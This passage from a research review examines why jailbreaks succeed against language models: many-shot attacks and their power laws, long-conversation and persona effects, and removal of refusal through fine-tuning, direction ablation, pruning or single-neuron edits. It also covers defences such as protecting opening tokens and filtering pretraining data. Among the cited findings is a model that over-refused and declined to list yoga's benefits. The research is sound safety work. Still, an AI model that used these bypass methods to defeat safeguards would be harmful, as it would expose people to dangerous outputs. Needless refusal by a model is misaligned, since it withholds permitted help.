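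Success rates say little while an attack is still failing, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability of particular harmful answers. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. After n examples, the average loss followed a power law:

loss(n) = C · n^(−α) + K.

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor. When K is zero, plotting the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of n gives a straight line with steepness α.

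The difference between height and slope matters a lot for defence. If K is 0, α is 0.5 and C is 4, the loss after 64 examples is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. If safety training doubles C to 8, the attacker needs 256 examples, only four times as many, to bring the loss back to 0.5. If training instead leaves C at 4 and halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs 4,096. If α were zero, adding examples would not reduce the loss.

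Ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised the curve but did not flatten it. Anil and colleagues also trained models to respond harmlessly to the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples. When they tested the supervised version with up to 30 examples, the slope was again largely unchanged.

On six harmless tests covering subjects such as trivia, common sense and logic, the loss on correct answers also fell as a power law in the number of examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples on many tasks, so the attack may work better on larger models.

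Anil and colleagues see this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. They also analysed simplified versions of induction heads, parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in the text, and found that these could produce power laws. But quite different processes can also produce power laws, and Anil and colleagues left open whether real models use these mechanisms.

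The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the final request was about deception, examples only about discrimination did not work, but a mix from every other category worked about as well as examples of deception. This may be because a varied set shows the model that the assistant in the dialogue complies with harmful requests in general, not just one kind.

### Context as evidence

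One explanation for these curves is that the model acts as if it were inferring what kind of text it is reading. It starts with a low probability that the assistant in the text is harmful, and each example is evidence that raises that probability. Wolf and colleagues rely on the same idea when they treat the model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a formula that separates a behaviour's starting probability from how readily a model learns it from examples. They fitted it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version gave unsafe behaviours a lower starting probability, but with enough examples the estimated probability approached its maximum in both versions. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training raises the curve without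 flattening it.

Experiments on small models suggest that safety training could do more than lower a behaviour's starting probability, depending on the method and the amount. Arora and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the probability the models initially gave each source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before they stopped reverting to the other sources. Preference optimization also changed what the models had learned about each source.

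A later version of the idea gives a formula for when behaviour will switch. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the odds that a model shows a behaviour after N examples of it:

ln(odds) = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α).

Here b is the starting point and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes each further example count for less. The α here is not the slope in Anil and colleagues' law. The term a · m represents activation steering, in which researchers push the activations along a chosen direction with strength m.

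Suppose there is no steering, b is −6, γ is 0.75 and α is 0.5. The probability of the behaviour stays low at first and then rises quickly, from about 5% after 16 examples to 50% after 64 and 95% after 144. If safety training lowers b to −9, the starting odds fall by a factor of about 20, but the probability still reaches 50% after 144 examples.

In Wolf and colleagues' model, doubling the distance to even odds only doubles the prompt length needed, but with the diminishing returns in this case, it quadruples the number of examples needed. Safety training therefore gives more protection than their calculation suggests, though the protection is still limited.

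Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and values, with up to 128 examples. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths held out from the fitting. They didn't hold out longer prompts, so the result doesn't show that the formula can forecast a long attack from a short one. Agreeing with a statement about ruthlessness is also quite different from giving instructions for a crime.

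In Bigelow and colleagues' model, the loss shrinks faster than any power of N once the behaviour is nearly certain, so the curve differs from the power law. Arora and colleagues compared four formulas, including a power law, on seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Average errors were all between 16% and 17% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models reason in this way. The general pattern of learning from examples is therefore much better established than any one formula for it.

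### Whether success rises smoothly on newer models

The law has held for some models newer than those in the original study. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) replicated it on Llama 3.1 8B, and Arora and colleagues' comparison included the largest Llama 3.1 model. But these models date from 2024, so the fits don't establish that the law holds for the leading models of 2026.

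Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found a much less regular pattern. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Attack success often peaked early, fell as they added examples, and rose again near the maximum length. It depended more on context length than on the number of examples.

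Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones at weakening refusal, and better on the Llama models. Ordinary prose worked even better on some models, and meaningless filler also worked. If these results are typical, learning from harmful examples can't be the main reason that long prompts weaken refusal.

In their main experiments, however, Kim and colleagues also told the model to adopt a role meant to weaken its safeguards. With an ordinary instruction, models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The added text may have changed how strongly the models followed the hostile role, in which case the experiments measured a combination of attacks. They also counted successful answers, whereas the power law describes probabilities. A success rate can jump or stall while the underlying probability changes gradually. But this difference in measurement alone wouldn't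 explain why harmless text worked so well.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a model converse with a second copy of itself, which played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. These conversations build up context more naturally than a prompt containing hundreds of invented exchanges. The table gives the share of the model's replies that a safety classifier judged safe.

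| Model | Subject of request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the safe share fell by about 47 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 19 over the next 45. This looks like the diminishing returns in the evidence-based accounts, but Salmani and Lewis did not fit a curve, and they used only two harmful requests.

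Salmani and Lewis also found that the simulated user's messages generally became safer over the conversation while the model's replies became less safe. This suggests that earlier turns affected the replies, since the latest message alone should have led to safer ones. They caution that a message that looks harmless can still refer back to a harmful goal. They did not run equally long harmless conversations before making the same request, so they could not separate the effect of earlier compliance from the effect of length.

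### Fading instructions

In a long dialogue, a model may also give less weight to instructions from the beginning. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, which found that models keep to a character set in the system prompt noticeably less well after a few turns. Li and colleagues attributed this to "attention decay", in which the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows.

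The attention a token gives to earlier tokens adds up to a fixed total. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token instruction would receive 20% of it in a 1,000-token context but only 1% in a 20,000-token context. Real models concentrate their attention on some tokens, so the loss may be smaller.

Fading could explain why a chatbot stops following a rule in its developer's system prompt. It explains the loss of trained refusal less well, because trained refusal is stored in the weights and does not depend on attention to a particular passage. A long context might still draw attention away from the harmful request, as suffixes found by search do, but the model would then be failing to detect the harm rather than ceasing to follow an instruction.

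Length alone does not seem to weaken refusal reliably. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of harmless padding on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. With up to 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, or to half its original level according to the main text.

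Even Grok's lower refusal rate is poor evidence of a jailbreak, because at 200,000 tokens its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero and it had largely stopped working. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks fell by half, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. Context length clearly affects refusal, but these results show no general drift towards compliance.

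### Movement away from the assistant character

Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of speaker, and later training teaches it to play one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant. Lu and colleagues studied how firmly three open models stay in this role. They recorded each model's activations while it played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a poet or a ghost, and subtracted the average activation for these characters from the average for the model's default behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. When a model's activations are high on this axis, it is behaving much as it does by default.

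They next had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing. The models moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest user message, although the earlier conversation influences what the user says next. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The word "drift" can therefore mislead, because most of the effect did not come from small movements adding up from turn to turn.

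One of their examples shows that the movement can reverse. A user told Qwen 3 32B to play a character who arranges insider trading, and it began supplying unethical information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the normal range, and it then refused another harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Refusal partly recovered even though the context was longer and still contained the hostile instruction, which would not be expected if length steadily weakened refusal.

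Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position is linked to harm by having models play various characters in the first turn and asking an unrelated harmful question in the second. Models further from the default assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

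They also tested the link by intervening with what they call activation capping. At selected layers, the method replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, the position is 2 and τ is 5, the method adds 3v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. For Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

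This is good evidence that the model's character affects whether it refuses, but it doesn't make persona drift a separate cause. Most of the role-play prompts worked in a single turn, and Wei and colleagues had already used competing objectives to explain why such prompts work. The axis also appears to come partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. A prompt that calls up a different character may therefore set what the model learned in pretraining against its safety training.

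### The same attack under different personas

In August 2026, Park, Kim and colleagues showed in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* how much a persona can change the effect of an existing jailbreak. They prepared three kinds of attack against seven open models with no persona. They then reused the same attacks after giving each model a system prompt that described one of five personality traits and did not mention safety.

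One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the prompt described a conscientious personality. The same persona raised the success rate of a second attack on that model by only four points and did not change that of a third. Personas could also protect a model, and the most protective one lowered an attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. Without a jailbreak, no persona made any of the models answer the harmful requests.

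Park and colleagues report that at least one persona raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. We would expect 17 or 18 even if the personas had no systematic effect, because the version without a persona would then have the highest of the six rates only about one time in six. The largest shifts are much harder to attribute to chance, since each rate came from 50 requests.

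Further tests on Llama 2 13B suggest that the persona's meaning mattered as well as its wording. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each description and found that the trait described explained about 74% of the variation in success rate. Fifteen ordinary role prompts, such as one for a philosophy tutor, changed the success rate by −10 to +50 percentage points.

None of these effects built up over a conversation, because each persona came from a system prompt at the start and the attack followed immediately. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may not generalize evenly across these conditions, which would be mismatched generalization. To test this, researchers could train a model to refuse the same attacks under many personas and see whether new personas still changed the results.

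### Whether long contexts are only missing from safety data

Wei and colleagues' definition of mismatched generalization seems to fit the many-example attack well. Safety data probably contains few prompts with dozens of harmful exchanges, while pretraining data includes many long, repetitive documents. If this missing safety data fully explains the attack, training on such prompts should stop it.

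Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning largely stopped additional examples from making a harmful answer more likely, contrary to Anil and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-example attacks that ended in an appropriate reply, harmless conversations and number puzzles. On three of their four test sets, adding examples then had no effect on the likelihood of the harmful answer or even reduced it slightly. On the fourth, adding examples still made the harmful answer a little more likely.

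With the longest prompts tested, the share of appropriate replies rose from 4–79% before training to 96–100% afterwards, depending on the test set. The model did not refuse harmless requests more often. It also learned to label digits as odd or even from examples in the prompt about as well as before, so the training had not damaged in-context learning in general.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to their use of more varied conversation formats in training. The range of lengths may also matter. They trained on prompts with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the type, and tested with at most 48, while Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested with up to 30. Recovery training showed a similar pattern, protecting best at the lengths covered in training. Neither study tested a model trained on dozens of examples against attacks with hundreds.

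A lack of long prompts in the safety data can explain why safety training fails to stop the attack, but not why some long prompts work and others fail. In Anil and colleagues' experiments on deception, long prompts with examples from one unrelated category failed, while equally unfamiliar long prompts with varied examples succeeded. The safety data presumably contained little of either kind. The lack of long prompts also doesn't explain why harmless tasks follow a similar law.

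When Anil and colleagues changed the labels that marked the speakers in the invented dialogue, the height of the curve changed but its slope hardly did. The attack generally became more effective, possibly because the new formats differed from those in the safety training data. On this interpretation, the two explanations are compatible, because gaps in the safety data affect how likely a harmful answer is at the start and in-context learning determines how fast that probability rises.

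Kim and colleagues' results with harmless text favour the missing-data explanation more strongly. It is hard to see what pattern of compliance a model could learn from ordinary prose, which contains no requests or answers. A series of harmless answers might still teach a model that the assistant always answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest something similar.

### Whether in-context learning is a competing objective

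Behaviour drift could also be reduced to competing objectives. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing patterns, and safety training rewards it for refusing. After a long series of compliant answers, continuing the pattern conflicts with refusing. Wei and colleagues gave almost the same explanation for the compliant opening, but here the pattern is in the earlier turns.

Several results suggest that the pretraining objective competes with safety training here. Harmless tasks follow the same kind of law, and larger models, which usually learn better from examples, also tend to be more vulnerable. Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but left the model able to learn it from the prompt.

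Strengthening the influences against compliance can also make jailbreaks less successful. Anil and colleagues tested a prompt containing 205 examples that succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Adding example refusals at the start reduced this only to 54%, but adding written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. A conflict between following instructions and continuing a pattern easily explains how a short instruction could outweigh hundreds of examples. An explanation based on evidence also has to assume that the model treats a warning as far stronger evidence than an example.

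Ackerman and Panickssery's repair is the main difficulty for this reduction. Their model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, so the tendency that competes with refusal seems to have survived, yet it no longer produced harmful answers. The training may plausibly have strengthened refusal in long prompts enough to override that tendency, but then the outcome depends on which contexts the safety data covers, which brings mismatched generalization back into the explanation.

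The many-example attack therefore looks like a combination of the original two causes. In-context learning pushes the model to comply, and safety training lacks the data to counteract that push. The drift proposal is still useful because it predicts how much context an attack will need and gives developers a reason to measure how quickly attack success rises with context length, as well as the success rate on short prompts.

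A more direct test would weaken the parts of a network that support in-context learning while leaving its refusal of short requests intact. If the slope then fell for both harmful examples and harmless tasks, the two would share a mechanism, as competing objectives implies. If it fell only for harmless tasks, the attack would depend on something else, which would greatly strengthen the case for a separate cause.

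## Removal of safety behaviour by changing the weights

The attacks described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Someone who can change the weights can alter the model until it answers requests that aren't disguised. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are free to download, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models for a fee. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well safeguards survive such changes, points out that safety tests often cover only the original model.

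### Whether this counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues defined a jailbreak as an attempt to get an answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. Editing the weights changes the model instead of the prompt, so it falls outside this definition.

One view is that removing safety behaviour by changing the weights is a different problem from jailbreaking. A base model with no safety training will answer many harmful requests, and that isn't usually called a jailbreak. A chat model that has lost its safety training is similar, and its answers don't show how the original model would respond to a jailbreak prompt.

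The other view is that safety training is easy to remove because of the same weakness that prompts exploit. If a small edit can undo safety training and leave everything else intact, the training must have changed the model only a little, and a prompt may be able to get around that same small change. Qi and colleagues take this view, listing fine-tuning alongside prefilling and suffixes found by search as attacks that work because safety training is shallow.

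### Fine-tuning and the first tokens

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the HEx-PHI requests. The share rose to 22.4% after two update steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. (In an update step, the training software adjusts the weights once, using a batch of examples.)

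Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of the answer. The chat model's predictions there were furthest from the harmful answers, so they produced the largest updates. Safety training had also changed the base model most at the start of an answer, so fine-tuning seems to undo safety training roughly where it had the most effect.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. It raised the share of harmful answers to 23.4% when the data were summaries of dialogues and to 15.4% when they were database queries. In a run of more than 600 steps on the summaries, most of the increase came in the first ten steps, after which the share was 22.1%.

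Qi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the chat model had learned to open its harmless answers with a stock friendly phrase, whereas the new examples began directly with the answer. This mismatch caused large updates to the opening tokens, which may have disrupted the stock refusals as well. The effect isn't universal. On a Gemma chat model, none of the three harmless datasets raised the share from 1.8% to more than 2.9%, possibly because the researchers trained Gemma with smaller updates.

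If refusal is lost at the opening tokens, protecting those tokens should preserve it. To test this, Qi and colleagues changed the training objective so that it multiplies the update for each token by

w = 2 / [1 + (P_new / P_old)^β].

P_old is the probability the original chat model gave the token, and P_new is its probability now. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely, w shrinks, and it shrinks faster when β is larger. Once a token has become ten times as likely, w is about 0.02 if β is 2, but 0.89 if β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the others, so the first five tokens were much harder to change than the rest of the answer.

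When fine-tuning starts, P_new equals P_old and w is 1 whatever the value of β, so the method does not restrain the first update. Qi and colleagues therefore also made the first updates very small and increased their size over ten steps. The table shows how often the Llama model gave harmful answers after fine-tuning with each measure alone and with both.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Small first updates only | Protected opening only | Both |
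|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

With both measures, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the share only to 4.6%, and fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised it only to 3.2%. The model still learned to summarize almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

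The results for harmful examples support the claim about opening tokens. Small first updates made no difference on their own, but protecting the opening cut the share by about two-thirds. The position of the protection mattered as well as its strength. Weak protection at every position left the share at 86.2%. Strong protection at every position cut it to 0.5%, but a model fine-tuned that way on maths problems solved 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

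The results for dialogue summaries do not support this explanation. Nearly all of the improvement came from keeping the first updates small, and almost none came from protecting the opening of the response. Large early updates may damage refusal wherever it is stored.

All of these figures come from plain requests. A model could keep its refusal openings and still have learned from the harmful examples to write a more harmful answer once something gets it past those openings. The method also requires control over the fine-tuning, so it could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service but not one that has released its weights.

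Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model they had given recovery training, which taught it to break off harmful answers. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised its share of harmful answers only to 2.1%, but fine-tuning on harmful examples raised it to 55.2%. This was lower than the 88.9% for the original model, but far above the success rate of prefilling against the same retrained model. Deeper safety training therefore protects much better against a prefilled harmful opening than against fine-tuning on harmful examples. The difference is unsurprising, because fine-tuning on whole harmful answers works against refusal at every position in the answer.

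### The refusal direction

Qi and colleagues measured what the model writes, while Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal inside the network in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that, in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Erasing this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction while the model runs is mathematically equivalent to a small permanent change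 to the weights, so a simple edit to the weights can remove refusal.

The edit did little other damage. For the largest model in each of five families, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because it covers topics such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse.

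The edit did not remove all refusal from the Llama 2 models, especially when they had their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The edited 7-billion-parameter model answered 79.9% of 159 harmful requests without the prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no comparable difference, and further tests suggested that the wording of the Llama prompt was only part of the explanation. But the Llama results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all refusal depends on one direction.

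Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and acknowledged that it might instead represent something like "harm" or "danger". According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, later work by Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. A model can apparently still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing.

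### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of comparing averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone, made up of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although performance became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

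Directions at right angles can still belong to the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one often changed the activations along the other in later layers. They therefore looked for directions along which the activations stayed the same at every layer when they erased the others, and found several. Erasing more of these independent directions together made Gemma 2 2B answer more harmful requests, and erasing four or more had a larger effect than erasing the original refusal direction. If the directions had all belonged to one mechanism, erasing extra ones should have added little. However, the researchers used the same target answers to find every direction, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

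They also searched for prompt suffixes that would suppress one of these independent directions. The resulting suffixes worked on 36% of requests, about as often as erasing the direction itself. This is some of the better evidence that edits and prompts can act on the same part of a model. But the researchers designed the suffixes to have this effect, so the result doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks usually work this way.

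In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that a model might refuse for different reasons, including dangerous requests, questions with missing information, and tasks the model cannot perform. In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

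Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The style of refusal differed. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it cite the law.

Erasing a direction was more selective. Across three models, erasing a direction computed from one set reversed between 0% and 74% of refusals on a mixed test, while erasing one computed from all 11 sets together reversed 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a core and add their own features to it. Erasing the single direction found in 2024 is therefore still a good way to switch refusal off, but that direction does not fully describe how a model refuses.

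### How few parameters carry refusal

Boyi Wei, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, asked how much of a network is needed for refusal. They scored every weight in two Llama 2 chat models for its importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to ordinary tasks. They then removed weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks.

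Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. To preserve this accuracy, the researchers had to separate the weights' importance for safety from their importance for other uses. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores regardless of their other uses, accuracy fell to about 35%. The model evidently uses some of the same weights to refuse requests and to understand them.

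Later studies reported smaller numbers. *Tripwire* (2026) cites two from 2025 in which removing fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in a layer broke safety behaviour. It also criticizes the usual method of choosing these neurons, which can select neurons that only correlate with a safety judgment or that matter for everything the model does.

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, changed the activation of one neuron in each of seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the models then answered about 92% of 100 harmful requests, roughly the same as when the researchers erased the refusal direction throughout the network. The simplest version of the intervention reduced scores on a knowledge test by 8.8 points, but a version adjusted to each prompt reduced them by only 0.6. These interventions left the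 weights unchanged, but they require the same kind of access as changing the weights.

Kazemi and colleagues could also examine the base versions of four of the Qwen models. Even before safety training, the same neuron responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. In three of the base models it responded to the harmful words, whereas in the chat models it responded at the template tokens just before the answer. Safety training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. Joad and colleagues cite a consistent earlier finding by Kissane and colleagues, that base models already refuse fairly often.

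*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, 2026) tested which weights produce refusal by copying weights from chat models into their base models. In two pairs of models, the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as the attention weights. All six searches for the most useful block of layers ranked layers 8 to 11 first.

Refusal is not necessarily stored only in these places, because disabling one part it depends on can stop it even if that part doesn't contain everything the model learned about refusal. Boyi Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the weights most important for safety and then fine-tuning the rest on ordinary instructions. With no weights frozen, 100 examples were enough to make the model answer 94% of harmful requests. With two-thirds of all weights frozen, starting with those most important for safety, it still answered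 89%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism and leaves it in place.

If so, some weight changes remove refusal differently from others, which would explain why the repair tested in *Behind Harmful Compliance* worked on only some of the altered models.

### What happens when the ability was never learned

A common interpretation of these results is that safety training adds a thin layer over abilities the model keeps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, calls this layer a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. If that is right, removing the wrapper should yield little when the model lacks the underlying ability.

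O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the main test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, using the full data for some models and filtering out documents related to dangerous biology for others. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. They then tested the models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves, but that a model is more likely to answer correctly if it has knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

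The filtered models did no better than chance when the questions did not show the possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects were not lower. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to models trained on the full data, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous topics. The two approaches did about equally well on the initial tests.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both the filtered models and the models with circuit breaking on encyclopedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and those models showed the dangerous knowledge again, whereas the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the articles couldn't have taught this knowledge, the models with circuit breaking must have had it all along.

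The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the dangerous topics. According to *Deep Ignorance*, attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This test is less direct, because the text can teach a model new knowledge as well as uncover what it already knew, but the difference in the amount of training needed is what the wrapper idea predicts.

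Other work supports the prediction but suggests a smaller advantage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after pretraining, and used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after unlearning if the developers had removed individual medical tokens from the pretraining data, but only 1.5 times as much if they had removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. *DETER* (2026), which tries to suppress dangerous knowledge during pretraining, cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning can greatly reduce the durability that earlier studies reported. The figure of 10,000 steps may therefore depend partly on the strength of the attack.

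Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that accurate labels are hard to obtain at the scale of pretraining data. Its method instead trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a chosen set of weights, which the developers can then remove.

Filtering is also limited because a model that lacks certain facts can still have the general ability to read and apply them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered models. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Filtering could also hardly stop a model from writing a threatening letter, which requires no special knowledge.

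These experiments show that a model can keep an ability that later training has suppressed. They measured knowledge rather than refusal, and the models had no ordinary chat training, so the results do not establish that refusal training in a commercial chat model works the same way. It likely does, because Qi and colleagues' model began giving harmful answers after training on a hundred examples, which could hardly have taught it everything it needed to answer requests in 11 categories of harm.

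### Whether removal reduces to the original causes

Mismatched generalization, on its narrow reading, does not apply to removal. The requests in these tests are plain, and the model refused nearly all of them before anyone changed its weights, so safety training covered them. Wei and colleagues defined the cause by the model's inputs, which excludes a failure to generalize to new weights. If the definition included weights, it would cover any case in which a network forgets something.

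Competing objectives is a closer fit, at least for fine-tuning on harmful examples, because the new training rewards compliance and this objective overrides the old one. But the two objectives compete during training, not when the user types a prompt, and after harmful fine-tuning a plain request is enough to get a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries has no objective opposed to refusal, so the loss of safety behaviour there is a side effect. Erasing a direction involves no training objective.

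Removal is therefore distinct from both original causes, but this does not make it a third cause of jailbreaks, because jailbreaks work on ordinary chatbots without anyone changing the weights. Research on removal provides evidence about how models store refusal, but it remains unclear how far this storage explains why jailbreak prompts succeed.

Some evidence suggests that removing safety behaviour by changing the weights is related to jailbreaking with prompts. The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues identified respond at the template tokens before the answer, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found that searched suffixes also have most of their effect. If refusal depends heavily on a signal at a few positions, an edit to the weights can delete that signal and a prompt can overwhelm it. Other results suggest that the two problems differ. Recovery training nearly eliminated the success of prefilling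 but left the model vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can apparently bypass the existing mechanism, which a prompt cannot rebuild.

Retained ability is a weak link between jailbreak prompts and weight changes. Filtered models resisted suffixes found by search better on average than models with circuit breaking, so lacking an ability can protect against prompts as well as weight changes. But this only confirms that a model must be able to produce harmful output for a jailbreak to work, as in Su and colleagues' statistical argument. It doesn't explain why one prompt works and another fails.

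A change to the weights can help cause a jailbreak in the strict sense. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned commercial models on data that included prompts exploiting competing objectives or mismatched generalization, and found that models efficiently learn to be susceptible to jailbreaks. The user still needs a prompt that exploits one of these original causes, but the prompt works partly because of the earlier fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning could have a milder version of the same effect if it weakens refusal enough that the model complies with a prompt the original model would have resisted.

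## Whether different jailbreaks work the same way inside the model

Jailbreak prompts may weaken the same refusal signal that editing a model's weights can remove. If every jailbreak weakened it through the same mechanism, protecting that mechanism would stop every attack, and distinguishing third and fourth causes might not be useful. Two causes may be too few if jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. Studies of activations support both possibilities, mainly because they test for different things.

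### One vector that blocks many jailbreaks

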